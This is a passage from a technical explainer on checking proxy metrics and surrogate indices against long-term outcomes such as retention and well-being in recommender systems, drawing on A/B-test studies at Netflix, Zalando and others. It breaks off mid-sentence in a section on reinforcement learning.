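This result supports the method, but the case was favourable because early employment is part of the long-term outcome that Athey and colleagues wanted to predict. A platform has a similar advantage when it uses early retention to predict long-term retention, but not when it uses viewing records to predict well-being. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough, and an analyst who stopped after one would have underestimated the effect by a factor of almost six. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that researchers have checked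 against long-term results.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is closer to personalisation, because it used an index of 18-month revenue to decide which customers to target. From the second month onwards, estimates of the average effect based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. Targeting with the index did about as well as targeting with actual 18-month revenue, though the comparison had little statistical power.

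### How the assumptions fail in a recommender

Ordinary recommendation logs lack the random assignment of an A/B test. For example, a service shows documentaries to people it expects to like them, and those people may already differ from other users in how happy they are or how long they stay. Correcting for this requires records of either everything about the user that influenced both the choice of item and the outcome, or the probability that the system would choose each item.

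Hidden common causes are a problem even in a perfectly randomised test. At a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, participants from media platforms doubted that anyone could ever fully separate the effect of early engagement on later engagement from the effect of shared causes, such as free time (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating for the Long Term*). In a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service, methods that relied on historical data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

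Free time can make surrogacy fail even if autoplay affects well-being only through viewing. Suppose two users both watch for an hour a day, one with autoplay and one without. The first needed autoplay to reach an hour and the second didn't, so the first probably has less free time. If free time makes people happier, the autoplay user will on average be less happy. The index doesn't account for this difference, so it overestimates the benefit of autoplay.

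Lost sleep illustrates the problem of unmeasured paths. Another problem arises when a treatment continues after the proxies are measured. If the service measures its proxies after seven days but keeps a new feed permanently, the feed continues to affect people after that week. A feed that slowly becomes repetitive may look fine in the first week. Sigerson and colleagues list such permanent changes as an open problem, because the classical form of surrogacy assumes that all of a treatment's effects pass through the early measurements.

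Comparability fails when users or products change, so a relation between proxy and outcome learned in winter, or before many new users arrived, may not hold now. Participants at the workshop generally agreed that an index works well only for changes similar to those it was built on. An index built from notification experiments could be very misleading about a new ranking algorithm. Deliberate attempts to raise a proxy can also break its relation to the outcome.

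The workshop's participants thought that short-run gains rarely become long-run losses. The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual safeguards against low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The participants' experience is reassuring about most product changes, but it compares early activity with later activity and doesn't show that either moves in the same direction as well-being.

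### Checks, bounds and partial answers

The experiment and the historical records aren't enough to check whether the surrogate index is valid. Athey and colleagues prove that its main assumptions have no testable implications when no data set contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. They could test these assumptions on GAIN only because its full results were available. Sigerson and colleagues therefore conclude that a platform can't validate an index without running at least some long experiments.

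Without such data, analysts can calculate how far the answer might be wrong. If the outcome has no limits, dropping the surrogacy or comparability assumption leaves every effect possible. Employment has limits, since a person either has a job or doesn't, but the ranges were still wide. With six quarters of GAIN data, the effect could lie between −18.6 and 12.4 points without surrogacy, and between −7.6 and 19.4 points without comparability.

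Analysts get narrower ranges if they are willing to limit the size of the hidden effect. When only surrogacy is in doubt, the true effect lies within

index estimate ± c × k

where c is the largest hidden effect they consider plausible, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that they can calculate from the experiment. If the treatment moves the proxies only slightly compared with the normal differences between users, k is close to 1. Autoplay's extra 10 minutes would probably fit that description. The original estimate of +0.2 would then allow true effects from 0.1 to 0.3 if the service was sure that hidden effects were no larger than 0.1 points. If it admitted that lost sleep might cost as much as 0.5, the range would run from −0.3 to 0.7, and the service would know that it couldn't rely on viewing time.

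A platform does better if it observes the long-term outcome for some people in the experiment. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) points to work by Kallus and Mao on how much precision early measurements add in this situation. One way to combine the data is to calculate the index for everyone, then correct it with the average gap between actual and predicted outcomes among those who were surveyed:

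effect = difference in index + difference in (actual − predicted)

If the respondents in each group are a random sample of that group, this estimate is right on average even when surrogacy fails. The correction would show that autoplay users are less happy than we would predict from their viewing.

The video service's survey limits how much the service can gain this way. With 2,500 answers in each group and a standard deviation of 2 points, the survey alone estimates an effect with a standard error of 0.057 points. Adding a proxy with a correlation of 0.33 reduces this only to 0.053. The combination would therefore clearly reveal a 0.5-point loss that the proxy missed, but it couldn't distinguish a 0.05-point loss from noise. Even the protection against large losses requires that people's willingness to answer doesn't depend on how they feel.

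### Relaxing surrogacy

The surrogate index compares groups of people and ignores which items they saw. Off-policy evaluation uses records of which items an older policy showed to estimate how well a new policy would do. Suppose the old policy showed a user a clip 90% of the time and a documentary 10% of the time, and the new one would show each half the time. Analysts weight the long-term outcome recorded after each documentary by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and after each clip by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, then average the weighted outcomes. This doesn't require surrogacy, because it uses the long-term outcomes themselves. But those outcomes are noisy, and large weights magnify the noise.

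Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two approaches. They split the expected long-term outcome for a user x, item a and short-term responses s into two parts:

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

Here g is the part that short-term responses such as clicks and likes can predict, and h is the part that depends on the item even when those responses are the same. Surrogacy amounts to assuming that h is zero.

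Their method weights each record by how much more often the new policy would produce the same short-term responses, rather than choose the same item. If users finish 20% of clips and 60% of documentaries, they finish 24% of what the old policy shows and would finish 40% of what the new one shows. A finished item gets a weight of 0.40/0.24 = 1.67, and an unfinished one 0.60/0.76 = 0.79. These weights are much less extreme than the item-based weights of 5 and 0.56, so they add less noise. A separate model estimates h, to account for what can't be inferred from whether a user finishes an item.

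The estimate is right on average if surrogacy holds, or if the model for h correctly predicts the difference in long-term outcome between any two items that get the same short-term responses. The second condition requires the model to predict, for example, how much better off someone is after finishing a documentary than after finishing a clip, but not how happy they are overall.

In simulations with a moderate violation of surrogacy and 1,000 records, Saito and colleagues' method had a mean squared error 71% lower than that of a surrogate index. They also used data from a three-week test of three recommendation policies on about four million users of a music-streaming platform. They tried to predict streaming on day 21 from responses up to day 7 and records of an earlier policy. The surrogate index had 11% to 19% more error than their method, and the best standard off-policy method had 9%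 to 15% more.

These improvements are useful but modest, and they cover only three weeks and an outcome that is itself engagement. The method still assumes comparability, which Saito and colleagues note could fail if, for example, people prefer different songs in different seasons. The method can also train a new policy directly, which an ordinary surrogate index can't do because it contains no items. But to learn h for well-being, the video service would need long-term answers linked to particular items, and it has very few.

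*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the surrogate index to cases with hidden common causes. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) uses a short period of data to estimate the long-term value of policies that make a series of decisions. This requires assuming that the early measurements capture enough that later decisions don't matter to the final outcome.

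*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) explains that without such an assumption, the noise can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, unless the data include everything about the user's situation that carries long-term effects forward. If a new policy is twice as likely as the current one to make each of ten recorded choices, that user's record gets a weight of 1,024. The paper follows recent work that reduces this problem by evaluating only policies close to the current one. If the new policy were just 5% more likely to make each choice, the weight would be about 1.6.

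## How are proxies checked against past experiments?

Recommender companies run enough A/B tests to check a proxy the way medical researchers check a surrogate, by testing whether effects on the early measure predict effects on the final outcome. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year.

Each test supplies only one data point, even if millions of users took part. The usable collections are also much smaller than the total number of tests run each year, because most tests end before a long-term outcome can be measured and the analyst wants tests of similar changes. The collections described below contain 15 to about 500 tests.

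### Noise that both metrics share

The simplest calculation, the correlation between the estimated effects on the proxy and those on the north star, can be badly wrong. Suppose the video service tests a feed identical to the current one. By chance, the test group contains slightly more keen viewers, so its viewing time and retention both look slightly better. In another such test, the control group has more keen viewers, so both metrics look slightly worse in the test group. After a hundred of these tests, the estimated effects on the two metrics would be clearly correlated, even though the feeds were identical in every test.

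This happens because the same users supply both estimates:

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

Suppose the true effects on viewing time and retention are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The noise in each estimate has a variance of 2, and the two noises correlate at 0.6. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) reports noise correlations of about that size for many metrics in a large recommender. The noise covariance is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and each estimate has a total variance of 1 + 2 = 3. The estimated effects therefore correlate at 1.2 / 3 = 0.4, which would make viewing time look like a fairly good proxy for retention even though it is worthless.

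Larger tests reduce the bias, but adding more tests of the same size only makes a biased estimate more precise. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* examines 96 comparisons at Netflix between a short-term and a long-term metric. The line relating effects on the two metrics was about 50% steeper with one million users kept from each test than with 15 million.

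Shared noise can even make a proxy and an outcome look positively correlated when the changes being tested move them in opposite directions. For example, people who click a lot may also watch a lot, but changes that make titles more like clickbait raise clicks and reduce watching.

Splitting the sample removes the shared noise most directly. The analyst randomly divides each test's users into two halves, then estimates the effect on viewing time from one half and on retention from the other. A surplus of keen viewers in one half doesn't affect the estimate from the other, so only real effects can make the two estimates move together. In the example, the expected covariance falls from 1.2 to 0. But each estimate now uses only half the users. A jackknife uses more of the data by comparing each user's result with an estimate from everyone else in the test, but this takes a lot of computing when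 there are millions of users.

A method that needs less computation estimates the noise covariance from differences between individual users and subtracts it. On the Netflix tests, this reduced the median bias by about 63%. The benchmark was the corrected result from the full-size tests, so the figure indicates how well the method works on smaller tests but doesn't independently check its accuracy.

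Tripuraneni and colleagues use a hierarchical model instead. They assume that the true effects of all the tests come from one bell-shaped distribution, and that each test's estimates scatter around its true effects by a known amount. They then find the distribution of true effects that best fits all the estimates. Larger, more precise tests get more weight.

### Picking the best proxy from a list

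A better estimate of how closely each proxy tracks the north star doesn't always produce a better ranking of proxies. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example with two candidate proxies, A and B.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of noise | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A is the better proxy, and it ranks first with or without the correction. But the observed covariances are uncertain because each is estimated from a limited number of tests. Subtracting the noise covariance shrinks the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves that uncertainty almost unchanged, so the analyst would need 16 times as many tests to rank the corrected figures as reliably as the uncorrected ones.

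The example assumes that proxies with more shared noise are also better proxies. This is plausible because shared noise reflects how closely two metrics are related across users, but the clickbait case is an exception. Provenzano tested the assumption on 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Provenzano split each experiment's customers into halves to measure agreement between each proxy and the north star without shared noise. The candidates ranked similarly on this measure and on the amount of noise they shared with the north star, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

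In simulations modelled on these experiments, the uncorrected method ranked 82% of pairs of proxies correctly. The most aggressive correction ranked 64% correctly, while a mild one, which adjusted only for noise in the proxy itself, did best with 85%. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulations, the uncorrected method fell to 60%, below nearly all the corrections. The methods that did better in the simulations also did better in the real experiments, but no single difference was statistically significant.

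Zalando's archive was a hard case because only about 10% of the variation in estimated effects on the north star metric was real, and a few experiments dominated the results so heavily that, for a typical candidate proxy, the effective sample size was about ten rather than 262. A company with more precise data might do better with a full correction.

Even a team that ranks candidates without a correction has to remove shared noise when it estimates how well the winner performs. When Provenzano used the same customers to choose and score decisions, the uncorrected method's apparent reward more than doubled.

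### Proxy quality

A proxy can track the north star closely and still be useless in a small test, because the test can't measure the treatment's effect on the proxy precisely. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define proxy quality as the correlation between the treatment's true effect on the north star, which the team wants to improve, and its estimated effect on the proxy, which the team uses to make decisions.

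Let N be the true effect on the north star, P the true effect on the proxy, and e the noise in the estimate of P. The noise is unrelated to N, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but it does add to the variance of the estimate:

quality = Cov(N, P) / √[Var(N) × (Var(P) + Var(e))]

Dividing the top and bottom by √[Var(N) × Var(P)] gives

quality = latent correlation / √(1 + noise variance / signal variance)

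The latent correlation is the correlation between the true effects. The signal variance, Var(P), measures how much the true effects on the proxy differ from test to test. The same kind of shrinkage limits how well a proxy can match a noisy survey, but this formula applies it to only one of the two measures.

Noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose the video service is choosing between two proxies for retention. The number of series users finish has a latent correlation of 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8/n, where n is the number of users per group in hundreds of thousands. Clicks have a latent correlation of only 0.6, but their ratio is 0.5/n. With 100,000 users per group, proxy quality is 0.9/√9 = 0.30 for finished series and 0.6/√1.5 = 0.49 for clicks.

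The table's last two columns give the chance that the estimated effect on the proxy has the same sign as the true effect on retention. This chance is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π if the effects follow a bell curve centred on zero.

| Users in each group | Quality of finished series | Quality of clicks | Right direction, finished series | Right direction, clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 60% | 66% |
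| 550,000 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 69% | 69% |
| 1.6 million | 0.73 | 0.59 | 76% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.60 | 86% | 70% |

Clicks are the better proxy in tests with fewer than about 550,000 users per group, and finished series are better in larger tests. A service that used clicks in every test would gain almost nothing from running larger tests.

A team can also combine several proxies, choosing the weights that maximise the quality of the combination. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that this is the same problem as choosing investments for the best return relative to risk. Two proxies that move together do not both get high weights, just as an investor avoids putting too much money into two shares that rise and fall together. As the number of users in the test grows, the weights shift towards noisier but better-aligned proxies.

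The team tried this on 307 A/B tests of an industrial recommender, using three metrics hand-picked by experts. They set the weights using three quarters of the tests, evaluated the result on the remaining quarter, and repeated this until they had used every test for evaluation. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which the proxy changed significantly. Among the tests in which the north star changed significantly, the proxy score is the share in which the proxy moved significantly in the same direction, minus the share in which it moved significantly in the opposite direction.

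| Proxy | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Combination from an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The new combination had the highest score and quality, although its lead over the earlier method was small. Its quality of 0.302 still implies that the proxy correctly predicts the direction of an effect only about 60% of the time. Many of the errors would involve changes with almost no effect, where a wrong decision does little harm.

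### Sensitive metrics and aligned metrics

Metrics 1 and 2 in the table illustrate a common trade-off. Metric 2 changed significantly six times as often as Metric 1, but had a much lower proxy score. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern among 70 metrics in more than 300 experiments on a large recommender. Effects on more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with long-term effects on the north star. The north star's short-term value was the least sensitive metric and the best aligned.

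A combination of metrics is Pareto optimal if no other combination has higher sensitivity or a higher correlation with the north star without being worse on the other. To find such combinations, Zito and colleagues divided sensitivity into 14 ranges and searched each range for the weights that gave the highest correlation. A team then has to choose one combination from the resulting list, based on how many improvements it is willing to miss to avoid mistakes.

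Their north star was the number of daily active users, averaged over the last week of each 30-day test. They built a proxy from about 300 experiments and then used it in more than 500 related ones over the next six months. The proxy changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy also did so 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy and the long-term north star never moved significantly in opposite directions in these experiments, and the team had seen them do so in fewer than 1% of experiments elsewhere.

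Testing the proxy on later experiments makes this fairly strong evidence. However, the team built the proxy using the raw correlation, and they acknowledge that noise in the north star makes it hard to tell real agreement from shared noise. Their main safeguard is a long-term holdback, a group of users who receive none of the changes launched based on the proxy. Comparing this group with everyone else shows whether the launches together improved the north star. Holdbacks have shown that some launches were slightly harmful. The team also refits the proxy every five or six months.

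### Would the proxy have led to the same decisions?

A product team mostly needs to know whether to launch a change, and a proxy that misjudges the size of an effect may still lead to the right decision. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, using 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms. The tests compared 1,098 new versions, called arms, with a control group. The researchers predicted each user's average outcome over 63 days from its daily values in the first 14 days, then compared the conclusions from this surrogate index with those from the full 63 days.

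The index and the full results led to the same conclusion for about 95% of arms. Much of this agreement was to be expected, because about 79% of arms had no significant effect in the full results, and an index that never found an effect would have matched all of those. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, so it must have disagreed with the full results on at least 7.5% of arms, which is more than the 5% implied by 95% agreement.

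If Netflix had launched every arm with a significant gain on the index, 79% of those launches would also have shown a significant gain after 63 days, and none would have shown a significant loss. The index's main fault was missing improvements, since it failed to flag 35% of the arms that showed a significant gain after 63 days.

The test was also easy to do well on, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days and both measurements come from the same users. Some of the agreement therefore comes from shared noise. Two-week tests may still be worthwhile. Finding 65% of improvements means Netflix would need about 54% more tests to find as many as before, and it could run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month ones. This assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the current ones and cost little to test.

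Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that a simple index built only from early values of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on. They also distrusted complicated indices because their coworkers want to know why an index changed. Early values are less useful when the outcome is a rare event, such as booking a holiday.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, judge a proxy by how much the north star would have gained in total if the proxy had been used to pick the winner of every past test. The version that looks best in a test has often benefited from luck, so its measured gain tends to exceed its true gain. Shared noise makes this winner's curse worse, because luck that raises the proxy also raises the north star. They therefore pick each test's winner using some of its users and measure the winner's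 effect on the others.

If the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the expected gain from launching every change with a positive effect on the proxy is proportional to proxy quality as defined by Tripuraneni and colleagues. Under this assumption, the two approaches rank proxies in the same order for tests of a given size.

On 123 past Netflix tests, this method estimated that a new launch rule would have increased the total gain by about 33%. The evidence was suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, but switching took little effort and Netflix adopted the rule. Splitting the users also mattered when comparing two candidate rules, because one looked far better than the other when the winners were chosen and scored on the same users' data, but the two looked about equal when different users' data was used for each step.

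### Blending the proxy with the north star

Sometimes a test measures both the proxy and the north star, and they disagree. Chou proposes deciding on a weighted average of the two estimated effects:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star

The weight *a* depends on how closely the true effects are related and how noisy each estimate is. As a test grows, the north star becomes easier to measure and *a* falls towards zero.

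Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star metric. About 60% of arms significantly affected clicks, while about 25% significantly affected plays. The table gives the best weights.

| Users in each arm | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (typical) | 52% | 48% |
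| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Suppose a change raises clicks by an estimated 1.0 and lowers plays by an estimated 0.5, measured on the same scale. With five million users in each arm, the blended effect is 0.52 × 1.0 − 0.48 × 0.5 = +0.28. With 25 million, it is 0.10 × 1.0 − 0.90 × 0.5 = −0.35, because the loss of plays is much harder to dismiss as noise in the larger test.

Chou calculated that the blend would give higher returns than either metric alone at every test size in the data, and that clicks alone would give higher returns than plays alone. These calculations use a model fitted to the same 15 tests, so they have yet to be confirmed on new tests.

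Chou's simulations show another danger of relying on the proxy alone. When a change has no effect on the north star, a team that tests the north star will wrongly recommend the change 5% of the time, as intended. A team that tests only the proxy will do so far more often, and its error rate usually rises with the number of users. With Chou's settings and a latent correlation of 0.8, the rate works out at about 28% with 1,000 users in each group and 45% with 20,000. This happens because many changes affect clicks without affecting plays, and a larger test detects more of those effects. The usual 5% limit controls false alarms about clicks, not about plays.

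### Unfamiliar changes, different users and other goals

Like the surrogate index, all these methods assume that the next test resembles the past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though they found little evidence against it in their data.

Changes to content quality are a likely exception. Sigerson and colleagues describe a YouTube experiment that demoted videos classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook saw a similar reversal when it started sending only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first but was higher after a year. A proxy validated on ordinary ranking changes could have led either company to reject a change that later increased use.

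A test may also end before the north star metric shows the full effect. Workshop participants said that on social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half of its full effect on daily active users. If the platform in Zito and colleagues' study behaves similarly, the study's 30-day tests measured only about half of the long-term effect.

In *Policy Learning with Weak Signals*, Koch, Chou and colleagues (2026) examined how results varied among users in two Netflix tests, one with about 20 million users and the other with about 15 million. They divided users into 100 groups by predicted engagement and length of subscription. Giving newer titles more weight in training the recommender worked better for highly engaged users with shorter subscriptions, while adding information about newly launched titles worked better for less engaged users with longer ones.

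The separate estimates were very noisy, even with an average of over 150,000 users per group. In a simulation with a similar amount of noise, following each group's own estimate gave the wrong choice for 45% of groups, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Koch and colleagues got useful results only by smoothing, which lets each group's estimate draw on those of similar groups. In both real tests, a personalised policy based on the smoothed estimates beat giving everyone the same version.

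These tests measured engagement directly and didn't check a proxy. To check a proxy for each group, a company would need to measure the effects on both the proxy and the north star in every group, across many tests. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a method for scoring an existing proxy and finding the user segments where it fails, though segments are much coarser than individual users.

The companies validated these proxies against business metrics, such as daily active users and plays, but the video service could use the same methods with its well-being survey. Its 5,000 answers a quarter can serve many tests at once if it assigns users to each test independently. Suppose it runs 25 tests a quarter, and their true effects on well-being have a standard deviation of 0.02 points. Each estimate would have the standard error of 0.057 points calculated earlier, so only about 11% of the variance in the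 estimates would come from differences in the true effects, much as at Zalando.

If a proxy's true effects correlated at 0.6 with the true effects on well-being, the service would observe a correlation of about 0.6 × √0.11 = 0.20, even if it measured the proxy perfectly. After a year and 100 tests, the standard error would be about 0.10, so the service could barely distinguish a good proxy from a useless one. Four years of tests would halve the error, but by then the users and the product might have changed too much for the early tests to still be relevant.

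## How accurate must a proxy be to choose for one person?

How accurate a personal proxy must be depends on how much the options differ for the user, how many there are, how well one choice would suit everybody, and what kind of errors the proxy makes. These factors can lead a weak proxy to improve a recommender's choices or a strong one to make them worse.

### Only the order of one person's options matters

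Suppose the video service can give each user a calm feed or a lively one. Next quarter, Ana's well-being would be 5.1 with the calm feed and 5.0 with the lively one, while Ben's would be 6.9 and 7.0. A proxy that scores Ana 5 and Ben 7 whichever feed they get correlates almost perfectly with their well-being, but it can't help the service choose a feed for either of them. Another proxy scores Ana 2 for calm and 1 for lively, and Ben 1 for calm and 2 for lively. Those scores are far from their actual well-being, but the service would choose the better feed for each user by picking the one with the higher score.

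A user's usual level of well-being cancels out when the service compares options for that user, so the correlations found for posts and Likes are weak evidence of how well the service could use the same data to choose a feed.

A proxy can even correlate strongly with the outcome and be wrong every time. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give an example with two equations:

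proxy = A + αX + noise
outcome = −A + αX + noise

Suppose a treatment raises everyone's proxy by 1 and lowers everyone's outcome by 1, while a personal characteristic that only some people have raises both measures by 10. The proxy and the outcome then correlate at 0.94, because the characteristic affects them much more than the treatment does. A system that maximised the proxy would treat everyone, which would harm them all.

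Predicting an outcome instead of an effect has also led to poor choices in practice. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with over 53,000 college students in New York. In its first year, reminders to renew financial aid applications raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points. Choosing whom to remind by picking the students least likely to file on their own did very poorly, because the reminders worked better on students who were already fairly likely to file. Reminding half of the students, starting with those who had middling chances of filing on their own, would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

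Predicted outcomes can be a better guide than estimated effects, because estimated effects are much noisier. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) describes an advertising case in which a model that predicted who would buy was better at finding the people most influenced by an advert than a model built to estimate that influence. This worked because the characteristics that predicted buying also predicted the advert's effect. But the advertiser was choosing among people. When a service chooses among options for one person, a prediction of well-being is useful only if the prediction changes with the option.

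### What a given accuracy gains

A simple model shows how accuracy affects the result. Suppose the service has m options for one user. Their true effects on that user follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the proxy's scores also follow a bell curve, and the two correlate at ρ across the options. If an option's score is z standard deviations above average, its expected effect is ρσz above average. The service picks the option with the highest score, so

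expected gain over a random pick = ρ × σ × E[max of m]

where E[max of m] is the average value of the highest of m random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the gain as a multiple of σ.

| Number of options | E[max] | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
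| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |

The gain is proportional to ρ, so there is no threshold at which a proxy becomes good enough. More options can make up for a weaker proxy. Choosing among 1,000 options with a correlation of 0.3 gains slightly more than choosing among ten with a correlation of 0.6. This calculation is only illustrative, because it assumes that the options are independent and that the proxy is as informative about the highest-scoring options as about the rest, which may not hold once a system optimises the proxy.

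A weak proxy does better than its error rate suggests, because most of its mistakes occur when the options are nearly equal. A proxy with a correlation of 0.3 picks the better of two options only 60% of the time but achieves 30% of the possible gain. If its mistakes were equally likely whatever the difference between the options, it would achieve only 19%.

The correlation in the formula should be the one among the options the service is choosing between, which may be much lower than the correlation over the whole catalogue. Suppose a proxy correlates at 0.6 with the true effects of all videos. An earlier stage then discards low-scoring videos, leaving candidates whose scores vary only 30% as much. Among those candidates, the correlation is about 0.22.

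The service can't observe ρ for Ana, but it can measure the gain across a group. It gives half of its users the proxy's choice and the other half a random pick from the same options, then compares the two halves' well-being. Xu and colleagues call this difference the surrogate's efficiency and the shortfall from the best possible choices its regret. In the simple model, the regret is (1 − ρ) × σ × E[max].

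Suppose the service has ten versions of its feed, and their effects on one user have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Choosing each user's version with a proxy that has a correlation of 0.3 would raise average well-being by 0.046 points. The service would need about 23,000 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Collecting them would take more than nine quarters, so the service could benefit from a personal proxy for years without being able to tell that it was working.

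### One choice for everybody

A random pick is a low standard, because a service that doesn't personalise can still choose whatever works best on average. Let c be the share of the variation in effects between options that is common to all users. If the service knows this common part exactly, choosing the best option for everybody gains

√c × σ × E[max of m]

A personal proxy used on its own must therefore have a correlation above √c to do better. If 80% of the variation is common, the correlation must be above 0.89, far higher than any yet found for well-being. If only 20% is common, it must be above 0.45.

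The service doesn't have to choose between the two. It can start from the average effects and adjust them for each user. If the personal signal correlates at r with the part of the effect that is particular to that user, the gain from the best combination is

√(c + r²(1 − c)) × σ × E[max of m]

The next table gives the gains for ten options, again as multiples of σ.

| Common share (c) | Correlation a proxy needs on its own | Same choice for everybody | With a personal signal, r = 0.3 | With a personal signal, r = 0.6 | Perfect personal choice |
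|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.54 |

In this model, any true personal signal helps, but only if the service weights it correctly. If the signal is a noisy estimate of each user's personal effects, with an r of 0.3, the service should multiply each estimate by r², or 0.09, before adding it to the average effect. If it added the estimates at full size, noise would dominate its choices. With a common share of 0.8, the gain would then be 0.89σ, compared with 1.38σ without any personalisation.

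A signal also has to be strong enough to change the choice for at least one user. If scores follow a bell curve, some users will always have scores extreme enough to do this, but a yes-or-no signal may never be strong enough. The feed in the earlier example raises well-being by 0.3 points for 60% of users and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest, so giving it to everyone gains 0.10 points on average. If a test correctly classifies each kind of user with probability q, giving the feed only to users it classifies as benefiting gains 0.26q − 0.08, which exceeds 0.10 only when q is above 69%. Below that level, even the users the test flags as likely to be harmed would benefit on average, so the service should ignore the test.

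Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría (2022), in *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?*, revised in December 2026, derive a similar condition for deciding which people to treat. They compare two ways of ranking people. The simpler one predicts what each person would do without the treatment, then uses the average effect among people with the same prediction. The other estimates each person's effect from all of their characteristics. Under certain conditions, the detailed estimates are better only if

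(correlation with true effects)² ≥ share of effects the simple prediction explains × squared accuracy of that prediction

The right-hand side is similar to c in the simple model, reduced to allow for the fact that the simple prediction is imperfect too.

They also tested the two rankings in an advertising experiment with 14 million users. When the advertiser could reach only the most promising 1% of people, the detailed estimates did better after a few thousand people had seen the advert, and with a million they produced nearly three times the value of the simple ranking. When the advertiser could reach half of all users, the detailed estimates brought no detectable gain, even with 8.3 million. So the same estimates can be accurate enough for one decision but not for another.

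### How much do tastes differ?

For engagement, the common share seems small. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. The model predicts that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random and by 12% if it ranked them by popularity. So popularity achieves about a quarter of the current system's gain over random recommendations. The simple formula would then put c at about 0.06 or less, although a home page with many titles is more complicated than a single choice.

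The model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment, which makes these estimates more credible. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a separate Netflix experiment in which better personal matching replaced some poorly matched hits with moderately popular titles that suited people better, and raised engagement.

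Nobody has a comparable figure for well-being, and the common share could be much higher. Most people feel worse after too little sleep, for example, whereas their tastes in films vary widely. If the main danger to well-being is something like autoplay, the service may gain more from measuring autoplay's average effect well than from building a personal proxy. If people respond in opposite ways, as the studies of teenagers suggest they might, no single setting for everyone will help much.

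### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Random and systematic errors can produce the same correlation. Random errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so they mostly cancel when the service averages many readings. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.3 and its errors are independent, averaging ten readings raises the correlation to 0.71, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.95. Systematic errors are in the same direction every time, so averaging doesn't remove them.

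Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a version of this for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes choices more likely when high rewards follow them. Each training step estimates the direction in which to change the policy. If K is the number of trials used for that estimate, its expected squared error is

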